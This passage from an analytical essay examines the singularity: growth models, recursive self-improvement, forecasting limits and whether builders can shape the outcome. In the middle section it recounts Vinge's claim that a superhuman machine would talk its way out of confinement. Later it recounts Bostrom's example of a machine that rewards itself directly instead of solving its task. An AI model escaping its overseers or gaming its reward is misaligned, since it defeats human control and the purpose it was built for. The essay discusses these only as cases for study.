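Von Foerster and his colleagues made their forecast conditional. Time reported that it assumed no large disaster such as a nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. They also thought people could prevent the outcome, and suggested a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births equal to deaths, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children. Some governments did push birth rates down, China's most harshly. But nobody built a worldwide control, and growth slowed largely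 because hundreds of millions of couples separately chose to have fewer children. In at least this case, the world left a supposedly inevitable path without a small group choosing the new one.

### What a divergence tells you

The population curve also fails when extended into the past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The equation does not hold that far back, and the infinite population it gives for 2026 should likewise be read as a sign that it does not hold near that date.

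Sandberg compares such infinities to those in the theory of gravity, which mark the theory's limits but don't make it useless elsewhere. A growth model can be accurate for centuries and still go wrong near the date of its infinity, because something it leaves out, such as the length of a pregnancy, starts to matter. He cites a version of the population model that accounts for the limits of human reproduction. In that version the infinity disappears, and its date becomes the point, around the year 2000, when growth begins to slow.

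The physicist Didier Sornette and his co-author Anders Johansen defend a stronger reading. They grant that infinities are idealisations but think these foreshadow an abrupt change of regime, as in materials about to break. The population case supports only part of this. The growth pattern did have to change before 2026, but it changed about sixty years early, and what followed was a gradual slowdown. From a divergence you can infer that the present pattern can't continue past a certain date, but not what will replace it or whether you'll notice the change when it comes.

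The economist David Roodman applied the same idea to output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BC. The model allows for random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model lacked something, such as natural resources, rather than a forecast. He also took it as a reason not to assume that steady growth is the historical norm.

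His data don't require a hyperbola. According to Sandberg, Hanson had studied a similar record in 1998 and found that a few exponential phases joined together fitted it better. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. On this reading, growth would not become infinite, but it could still be disruptive, because another jump of similar size would make the economy double every few weeks.

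In the usual account of the old feedback, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. The feedback stopped when richer parents began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra inventors. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers directly. If he is right, the relevant population is now the machines doing research, which connects this argument to Good's.

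### When self-improvement speeds up

Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an explosion. Whether they would depends on the returns to each improvement.

Suppose each generation of machines is 10% better than the one before, and the first takes a year to build. If every generation takes a year, improvement is exponential. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total time is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 years, so in theory infinitely many generations fit into a decade. If instead the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving themselves forever but never get more than about 22% better than the first. All three cases fit Good's description of a machine that designs a better machine.

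Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that people can measure. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700 since then. They ask what a 1% gain in efficiency does to the pace of further gains if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. The answer has two parts:

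- The direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Earlier work may make the next discovery easier, or it may have used up the easy ones.
- The effect that runs through AI. Better algorithms give more capable models, and more capable models help find better algorithms.

Each part is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in the pace of discovery for a 1% gain in efficiency. If the two add up to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself. If they add up to exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually dies out unless someone keeps adding people or chips. This sum is the exponent φ again. If it stayed above 1 forever, the model would diverge at a finite date, as the population curve does.

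The main objection is that returns diminish. Hanson raised it against Vinge in 1998, arguing that designers find the easy improvements first, so each smarter designer faces a harder problem than the last. Thorstad develops the objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, pointing out that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as playing chess, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree, saying that the first of the two elasticities is well below 1 in fields from farming to semiconductors.

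But the condition applies to the sum. Ideas can get harder to find while the number of capable researchers grows even faster, and evidence from farms and chip factories doesn't cover a loop that has only recently begun to matter. Diminishing returns therefore refute Good's "unquestionably" but don't show that an explosion won't happen. Thorstad's demand that the returns hold up throughout is fair against anyone who predicts unlimited growth, but someone who predicts only a burst of very fast progress needs them to hold up for just a few years.

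The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* raises a different objection. It estimates that about 30,000 people work on improving our models of the mind, so a single AI of human ability would add almost nothing, and would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on hardware. That seems right about one machine, but whoever owns a trained machine can copy it. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built copying into a 1985 model in which computing power per dollar improves faster as the community of human and machine researchers grows. Growth in the model becomes infinite between 4.6 and 21.5 years after machines reach roughly human ability, depending on how much money people spend on AI. The model assumes, however, that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of improvement, which Hanson and Thorstad dispute.

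Bottlenecks are a harder objection to answer. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps of equal cost, and AI helps with only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods in which progress feeds on itself and then stops doing so. Experiments may be the tightest limit, because even a brilliant machine researcher would have to wait for the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

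*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* avoids much of this dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI labour rivals human effort, total research effort would surge. Much of the growth in AI labour comes from companies buying more chips, so the argument doesn't depend on the elasticities exceeding 1. But companies would have to keep buying chips, and a shortage of power or investment may prevent that.

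### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues give rough numbers for their condition. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

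Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples, which on their figures adds about seven points to the index. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort would also have to triple for the next tripling to come as quickly. At 15% a point, better AI would supply nearly all of that increase. At 9%, it would supply slightly less than a doubling, so the next tripling would take longer unless the company hired more people or bought more chips. Companies are doing both on a large scale, so progress can be very fast even if the result is below the threshold.

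The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary a lot. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives roughly 4 times. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code each of its engineers merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Most of these numbers are self-reported, and some come from firms with a product to sell. Cunningham and colleagues find the sizes of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

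The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists other estimates, including a tenfold yearly rise. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the measured 9%. Other corrections could raise it. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold rises. At present the calculation is too imprecise to show whether we are just below the threshold or just above it.

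The acceleration may also be limited to a few tasks. AI could become extremely good at making AI training cheaper, a task where a computer can check each result within hours, without getting much better at running a hospital. In the model, algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the wider economy hardly changed.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), the organisation that ran the survey of technical workers. They list what could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts for some time.

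## The singularity as a limit to prediction

Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* magazine, asked Vinge what a singularity would mean for human culture. Vinge said that he used the word for the arrival of machines smarter than people because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, they will drive events.
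2. A lesser mind can't predict what a greater one will do.
3. So nobody can know anything now about the future after superhuman minds arrive.

Vinge supported the first premise by comparing how fast animals, people and machines could solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still, he argued, would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. For the second premise he relied mostly on analogies. He thought we would understand superhumans about as well as goldfish understand us, and he told Reason magazine that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

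"Unknowable" could mean three things here: that we can't predict what a superhuman mind will do next, that we can't predict how things will end up, or that the outcome would be too strange for us to understand even if someone told us. A dog can predict that its owner will come home at about six, though nobody can explain to it what a job is. You can't predict next week's lottery numbers, but you'll understand them when you see them. Evidence for one kind of unknowability is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

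### Chess against a much stronger player

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He says you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. This is roughly right, because if you could always predict its next move, you could play just as well by making that move yourself.

But you don't need to know the moves to know who will win. Chess players have ratings, and the standard formula for the weaker player's expected score in a game (a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½) is

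1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the difference between the two ratings. Suppose a club player with a rating of 1,500 plays a modern chess program with a rating of about 3,500. D is 2,000, so the expected score is about 0.00001, or one point in every 100,000 games. (The formula may well be inaccurate for such a large gap, but the club player should still bet on losing.) As the opponent gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier.

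Vinge reasons in the same way when he argues that people couldn't keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks you to imagine being a prisoner in your own house, with masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. He has little doubt that within a few years of your time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He predicts the escape without saying what the advice would be, so his argument works only if the second premise is false for at least some outcomes.

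The chess forecast works because the club player knows the opponent's goal. If the program might be trying to win, to lose, or to get all its knights into one corner, the player can infer from its strength only that it will probably succeed at whatever it is trying to do. Knowing the goal isn't always enough, because when two equally strong programs play each other, the player can't predict which will win. To forecast a world of superhuman minds in this way, you would need to know their goals and whether they have serious rivals. Bostrom thought the builders' values would largely determine those goals.

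### The replies of 1998

In the discussion that Hanson organised, the commentators concentrated on the claim that what follows the singularity is unknowable. This focus was new to Vinge, whose earlier conversations had mostly been with people who doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Hanson argued that minds don't fall on a single scale where each is unable to understand those well above it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have a general language, so Hanson saw little reason to expect a stronger mind to use concepts that nobody could explain to us. As an example, he noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He also pointed out that groups understand things no single member does, as Damien Sullivan did using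 the example of the Boeing 747.

This is a good answer to the goldfish and the flatworm, but it is mainly about understanding, not prediction. You can understand how a rival company works and still not know what it will launch next year. Speed matters too, because an explanation that takes ten years to follow can't help you forecast something that happens next month. Sullivan took Hanson's view further and argued that a broad-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything a superhuman mind could do. He compared the difference between them to that between computers with more and less memory. He may be right, but people won't have enough time if events are moving quickly.

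Hanson also denied that the limit has a sharp edge. He thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". We know less about 2050 than about 2030, but there is no date at which our knowledge suddenly vanishes. In the email debate of Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey added that the edge would keep moving away, since people who improved their own minds would see further as they approached it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a horizon of that kind. He still preferred the word "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person is travelling towards it. He said that the change from embryo to child is too large for that metaphor to seem right.

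Hal Finney, another participant, questioned the comparison with lower animals. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts still fit the few facts about people that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living with people. Finney concluded that we might be able to predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them. His example is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because insects' instincts fit their surroundings only after natural selection removed the insects whose instincts didn't. Nothing in a louse's instincts prepared it for insecticide, and we would likewise be meeting superhuman minds for the first time.

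The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that Vinge's view needed three separate hypotheses:

- Within a few decades, machines will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- If that happens, we can't make predictions beyond that point.
- New technology will make possible everything that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

Nielsen found the first highly questionable, because very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run everything. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He objected to the second because a prediction can be useful without being certain, as long as we don't give every possible future the same probability. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely.

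Nielsen answered the third hypothesis by arguing that we can learn a lot about what future technology can't do. As far as anyone knows, nothing can send a signal faster than light. Physicists showed in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Mathematicians have also proved that some problems, even of modest size, take an ordinary computer an impractically long time to solve. Greater intelligence doesn't remove any of these limits. Vinge had suggested that after the singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state and measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

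So "completely unknowable" is false if it means we know nothing at all. But Nielsen admitted that his limits are arguably not very interesting, and that he wasn't sure we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Somebody who wants to fix the constitution of a distant society needs forecasts about institutions, and physical facts such as the speed of light provide very few.

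Sandberg complained that many discussions of the singularity stop at the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after it. He said this ends inquiry in the way "It is the Will of God" does for religious believers, and he thought it also made people feel helpless. He had in mind the version in which people turn into something unknowable. Hanson then used Sandberg's remark against Vinge, asking him to rebuke fans who told others not to analyse the subject.

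Sandberg's point doesn't refute Vinge, because a belief can discourage research and still be true. But it does show that accepting Vinge's view would be harmful if he were wrong, because people who decide that the future is unknowable, when it is only hard to know, will never do the research that would reveal their mistake.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge replied to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim that it could not. He still found his milder starting point, that progress would become harder to understand than in the past, very credible.

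He had also come to find a less extreme picture of superhumans more plausible. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. Perhaps a superhuman's conscious part would be no deeper than ours but would have "extraordinarily good 'intuition'", because it drew on vast amounts of information processed outside its awareness. Such a creature would be fairly easy to imagine, so the flatworm would no longer be the right comparison. It might still be no easier to predict, because the difficult processing would be hidden.

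In response to people who thought analysis was pointless, Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans. He added that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition took years rather than days.

Vinge didn't always keep to the milder claim. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) says only that what comes after the singularity is intrinsically less knowable or predictable than earlier technological advances. Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), he was again calling the other side unknowable, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary. Yet the summary also has him making an important forecast about it. He doubted that the machines would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a fallback.

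In his 2005 talk, Vinge also recommended a reasonable way to think about the future. He told his audience of programmers not to trust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection, but to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. The singularity was one of his scenarios. In others, a disaster wiped out all computers, or hardware stopped improving and programmers maintained old code forever. He admitted that this method won't cover every surprise. It does give people something to look for and a way to change their minds, which they don't get from being told that the future is unknowable.

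A fair defence of Vinge would drop the word "completely" and rely on two points that the replies don't refute. First, we can predict a stronger mind's success only if we know what it wants, and nobody yet knows what superhuman minds would want. Second, what we can predict without knowing their goals, such as that they will obey the laws of physics, doesn't settle most of what people care about. Neither point makes the future unknowable in principle, and both could weaken as people learn more about the machines they are building.

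### Popper's argument from new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion without any superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the idea that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to predict its course, as Marx had hoped to do. The central argument, in the book's preface, has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
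2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step. If a physicist in 1900 had predicted in full what Albert Einstein would publish about relativity in 1905, she would already have had the theory, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper argued more generally that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would complete the prediction only after the event. He thought the same was true of a whole society of predictors. If he was right, superhuman minds couldn't predict their own discoveries either.

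Popper's argument is convincing about the full content of a discovery, but much less so about its outline, timing or effects. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described the properties of an undiscovered element, which another chemist found fifteen years later and named germanium. For decades, chip companies forecast roughly how many transistors they would fit on a chip several years ahead, before their engineers knew how to do it. Popper could correctly reply that these forecasts used knowledge people already had, but they still show that existing knowledge sometimes lets people predict quite far ahead.

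The third step follows only for the parts of history that new knowledge affects. Popper said so, and he allowed for conditional predictions, such as economists' forecasts of what will happen under given conditions. A demographer can estimate how many 70-year-olds there will be in 2060 because all of them are already alive, though even that forecast would fail if someone found a way to stop ageing. The scope of Popper's argument therefore depends on how much of history new knowledge will affect, which nobody knows in advance either.

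Popper's limit applied in 1800 and applies now, so on its own it gives no reason to expect a singularity. But it would restrict forecasts much more if discoveries came faster. Suppose that research speeds up tenfold, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may. Discoveries that would have taken 30 years would then arrive in three, and a forecaster who could once say something useful about the next 30 years might manage only the next three. (This assumes that better machines don't also make better forecasters, which they may.) Something like Vinge's milder claim then follows without his second premise. Hanson would still be right that our ability to predict declines gradually, but it would decline over a few years instead of a few decades.

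### How far ahead forecasters have seen

Recent AI forecasts have been poor even over three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

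The institute similarly says in a later paper, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People understood these outcomes but failed to predict when they would happen. The institute could write the Olympiad question three years in advance, and everyone knew what a gold medal would mean. No superhuman mind was involved either, so the misses fit Popper's account better than Vinge's. They are also easier to correct than random errors because most are in the same direction. Forecasters who know they tend to expect progress too late can choose earlier dates, though how much earlier is harder to say.

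One of Vinge's own forecasts was fairly accurate. In his 1998 replies, he suggested watching for whether the builders of very large systems gave up step-by-step engineering for methods closer to biology. If they did, he thought a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. In 2012, a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connections between brain cells) won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now train their leading AI systems on data instead of writing out the rules. Vinge got the method and the rough date right by asking what would have to change first. But this forecast was about the approach to the boundary, so it doesn't test his claim about what lies beyond it.

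Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If both groups are making the same mistake as before, those dates are too late. But the institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could win mathematics medals for years before meeting that standard.

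## The singularity as a moment when small choices have large effects

Prediction can also fail because small causes sometimes have large effects. In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, a talk given in Cambridge in February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points" at which an influence too small to measure determines a large result. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, a word that starts a war and a spore that ruins the potato crop.

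In each case the system has stored energy that very little work can release. The energy that burns down a forest comes from the wood, not the spark. Maxwell noted that the work needed to start such a process has no definite proportion to the energy it releases.

He called a system unstable if an infinitely small change now could make a finite difference after a finite time. We can't predict such a system, because we know the present only approximately. Chemists in his day faced this problem with gun-cotton, an explosive that sometimes went off by itself under conditions they didn't understand well. They looked for a kind that never would, even when its makers and storekeepers were a little careless, instead of trying to predict the explosions.

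Maxwell thought that people have more singular points than simpler things do, but that such points are rare even in a human life. Most of the time, you can predict what a crowd will do from statistics, or what someone of settled character will do from their past. He also thought that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of singular points when they occur. This can be consistent with his claim that prediction fails there, because a walker on a watershed may be able to see both valleys and choose one, even though nobody else could have predicted the choice. In thick fog, the walker would have to choose without knowing where each direction leads.

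### A ball on a ridge

Imagine a ball at rest on top of a smooth ridge. If something moves it slightly to one side, it rolls away, and it goes faster the further it gets from the top. Near the top, its distance from the ridge line grows roughly exponentially:

x = x₀e^(at),

where x₀ is now the first displacement and a depends on the shape of the ridge. The distance grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every period of length 1/a, which physicists call a time constant.

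Suppose x₀ is a micrometre, roughly a hundredth of the width of a hair. A metre is a million times as far, and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the ball gets there in about 14 time constants. If the time constant is one second, that takes 14 seconds. Starting from a nanometre, a thousand times less, adds only another seven. (Taken literally, the ridge fails Maxwell's definition, since an infinitely small push would take infinitely long to have an effect. For pushes of any real size, this hardly matters.)

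The value of x₀ determines which valley the ball ends up in, and draughts, dust and passing lorries all affect x₀, as does anyone who nudges the ball. Suppose the disturbances together shift the ball by a random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 micrometres. Someone who nudges the ball one micrometre to the left will then get the left-hand valley about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A nudge of 10 micrometres works 84% of the time, and one of 30 micrometres works 99.9% of the time. To be certain of the result, the person has to move the ball further than the disturbances could together move it the other way.

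Returning the ball to the top is easier early on, because after five time constants it is 148 times as far away as it was at the start.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, made the point about disturbances in the talk that asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. If one flap can do so, he said, then so can all the butterfly's other flaps, those of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of much more powerful creatures, including people. A flap that can set off a tornado can also prevent one. Lorenz proposed that such tiny disturbances may change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, but not how often they occur. (He left the question in his title open, partly because he wasn't sure that a butterfly's influence could cross the equator.)

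Weather also stays sensitive to small disturbances, whereas the ball on the ridge stays in the valley it reaches. According to Lorenz, small errors in the large-scale pattern double about every three days. New disturbances grow in the same way, so a flap next month can undo whatever a flap today would have caused. Someone who wants to fix the future needs a world that is sensitive now and stable later, and evidence of sensitivity alone doesn't show that it will ever become stable.

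### Vinge's avalanche

Vinge called people the initiators of the singularity and compared it to an avalanche. A person who sets off an avalanche decides when the snow comes down, but not which slope it comes down. Timing can still matter a lot. Ski patrols save lives by setting off avalanches with explosives while the slopes are empty, even though this doesn't change where the snow goes.

Vinge wanted the singularity's initiators to have influence over how it turned out, but he also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that even if every government were terrified of it, automation offers such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. The two claims are compatible because the initiators could still affect the outcome of a singularity they could not prevent.

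But Vinge's reasoning implies that competition would limit the initiators' choices. He rejected building rules into a superhuman machine because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines. The same would be true of any other precaution that reduces speed or ability. If he was right, the initiators could make only choices that didn't put them behind their rivals.

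Vinge looked for a choice of this kind in intelligence amplification, his term for using computers and networks to make people cleverer instead of building separate minds. He had hoped it would prove clearly safer, but in the end he was sure only that such projects deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an improved human one. He therefore didn't know whether his main suggestion would make the outcome better.

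Wood runs into the same difficulty in his Transpolitica essay. He quotes Maxwell's rock and spark and concludes that we must act before the singularity passes beyond human control, yet he defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". To reconcile these claims, he imagines that a terrorist has wired a nuclear bomb to a random radioactive trigger. We can predict that the explosion will be devastating even though we can't predict when it will happen. That is an excellent reason to disconnect the bomb, but it helps much less if we expect the singularity to happen anyway and want to shape what follows.

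### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom tried to show how the initiators might see where they were going. His argument has four steps:

1. If we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't anticipate what any of our actions would do.
2. But people will build the superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what these minds value.
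3. Minds with such advanced technology will be very good at making the world match their values.
4. So to predict what the world will be like, we mainly need to work out what its builders will value.

If we can foresee nothing about the future, every choice is as good as any other, and we lose nothing by acting as though we can foresee something. Only the cases in which we can foresee something should therefore affect our decisions. This argument doesn't show that anyone can predict anything.

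The rest of the argument leads to what Bostrom called the track hypothesis, which is that civilisations like ours have only one track ahead of them, or a small number. A track is a course of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it has started along it. Bostrom (1997), in *Attractors and Values*, had illustrated the hypothesis with a story that he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions, A or B, appears with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and adaptable that they take over the planet, using drugs and electrodes to win converts, and then start turning the universe into giant prayer wheels. Details vary, but every civilisation with religion A ends up in much the same state.

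If there is only one track, then, as Bostrom recognised, we are powerless to change how things turn out in the long run. Even with two tracks, there may be no one who chooses between them. In the story, chance determines whether A or B appears. Bostrom also stressed that we must be careful with the word "we", since all living people together could create a society without crime, but you and I can't. A civilisation may therefore be able to choose its track even if no individual or company in it can.

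The second step is the weakest. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might accidentally end up with the wrong values, but he treated this as a serious mistake that its builders could avoid. One of his own examples from the same period suggests that the mistake would be easy to make. *Predictions from Philosophy?* describes a machine with complete knowledge of itself and complete control over its own workings. Its builders want it to solve a physics problem and will reward it with pleasure if it succeeds. The machine notices that it can turn on the pleasure directly and loses all interest in physics.

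Bostrom's remedy was to make solving the problem the machine's final goal, so that pleasure could not substitute for a solution. But builders who hadn't thought of this would have built a machine that didn't share their aims, and they might not have found out until it gained control over itself. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom no longer treats it as normal for a machine to share its builders' values. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises the book as arguing that we have no special reason to think a superintelligence would share any of our goals.

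Competition is a problem for the third step. Even if each of several superintelligences has exactly the values its builders wanted, they may have to devote so many resources to defending themselves that none of them gets the world it wants. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several rivals, but he thought that if there were, economics would make parts of their behaviour predictable. He may be right, but a predictable outcome isn't necessarily one that anyone chose. For example, his list of possible tracks includes maximal reproduction, which Darwinian pressure might bring about even if no builder wanted it.

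The fourth step also has a gap, as Bostrom himself pointed out. We might know which value will prevail but be unable to work out what the world would then look like. For example, nobody can say what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure possible. How much this matters depends on the builders' aim. Builders who care only about pleasure can be content to know that there will be a lot of it. Others might tell the machine to carry out what people on average most deeply want, which is roughly another item on Bostrom's list. They would hand over the decision without knowing what it would be, like someone who leaves a fortune to trustees to spend on the public good.

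### Leaving the goals out

Yudkowsky took the opposite view from Bostrom in the same 1998 discussion. He thought builders shouldn't give the machine their own goals, and that it should start with the temporary aim of becoming more intelligent and then work out for itself what is worth doing.

He had two reasons. The first was that if there is a true answer to the question of what matters, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to find it and act on it. The second was that imposed goals are unsafe, because a machine that rewrites itself might change what the words in them mean. An order to serve humans would not protect us if the machine came to count robots as humans. By contrast, he argued, a goal that rested only on reasoning would collapse if the reasoning went wrong, and the machine would stop.

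If Yudkowsky was right about moral truth, builders who followed his advice would start a process that led to the same future whoever started it, as on Bostrom's single track, so they wouldn't be choosing that future. If he was wrong, they would still make an enormous difference, but without any idea what it would be. Yudkowsky accepted that his advice might be suicidal if morality depends on the observer. He later abandoned it and worked on how to give machines the right goals.

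### Causing, controlling and intending

People who say that builders could "determine" the future may mean that builders could cause it, control it, or intend it. You cause an outcome if it wouldn't have happened without what you did. You control it if you could reliably have got a different outcome by acting differently. You intend it if you were trying to bring it about.

In June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Historians still argue about whether a European war would have broken out anyway. If it wouldn't have, Princip caused the war, but he didn't intend it and had no way of keeping it small or deciding who joined in. He wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule and unite them, and a South Slav kingdom was formed in December 1918, a few months after he died in prison. That was roughly his goal, but he didn't control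 the outcome, which depended on a war between larger powers that could have ended differently.

Vinge thought that the event that sets off the singularity might surprise the researchers themselves, who would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". They would cause the singularity without choosing its result, like the butterfly in Lorenz's example that sets off a tornado. The builders of Bostrom's pleasure-seeking machine have more control because they intend a particular result, but they get a different one. To fix the future as the fixing claim describes, builders would have to cause the singularity, intend a particular result and get that result.

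### Cluelessness about distant effects

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can intend the distant effects of even an ordinary choice. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what we do. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his reasoning. Many important actions affect which people will exist, and many trivial actions help cause those important ones. Delaying a stranger by a minute, for example, may change which child the stranger conceives years later, and that child's descendants then affect other people. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

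Lenman raised this objection against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. But it is at least as much of a problem for someone who hopes to choose the distant future.

In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves replied by distinguishing simple cases of cluelessness from complex ones. In a simple case, you have no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects favour one action over another. Delaying the stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it might just as easily prevent one. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so you can decide based on the effects you can foresee. Lorenz's butterfly is also a simple case. In a complex case, you have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects this distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

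Even if the distinction holds, it does little to reassure the builders of a superintelligence, because many of their decisions look complex. Vinge's amplification project would keep people involved, but it might also create a dangerous elite. If a company publishes a method for making its machines safer, its rivals may build safer machines, or they may feel able to build their own sooner. In both cases, the opposing effects don't cancel out as they do with the two possible tyrants.

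A more hopeful reply is that we can foresee some effects in general terms. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow strategies based on them even though we can't trace the effects of any single act. Lorenz similarly thought that a week's average temperature might be predictable when each day's weather is not. Engineers who test a machine before switching it on generally have fewer accidents, which gives builders a reason to test. But a tendency shows up over many cases, and each builder may face the decisive choice only once.

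*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that high stakes we can't foresee don't undermine ordinary judgements about expected value. This seems right, and it means that a builder who can prevent a foreseeable disaster should do so, whatever may happen in ten thousand years, but not that the builder controls what happens then.

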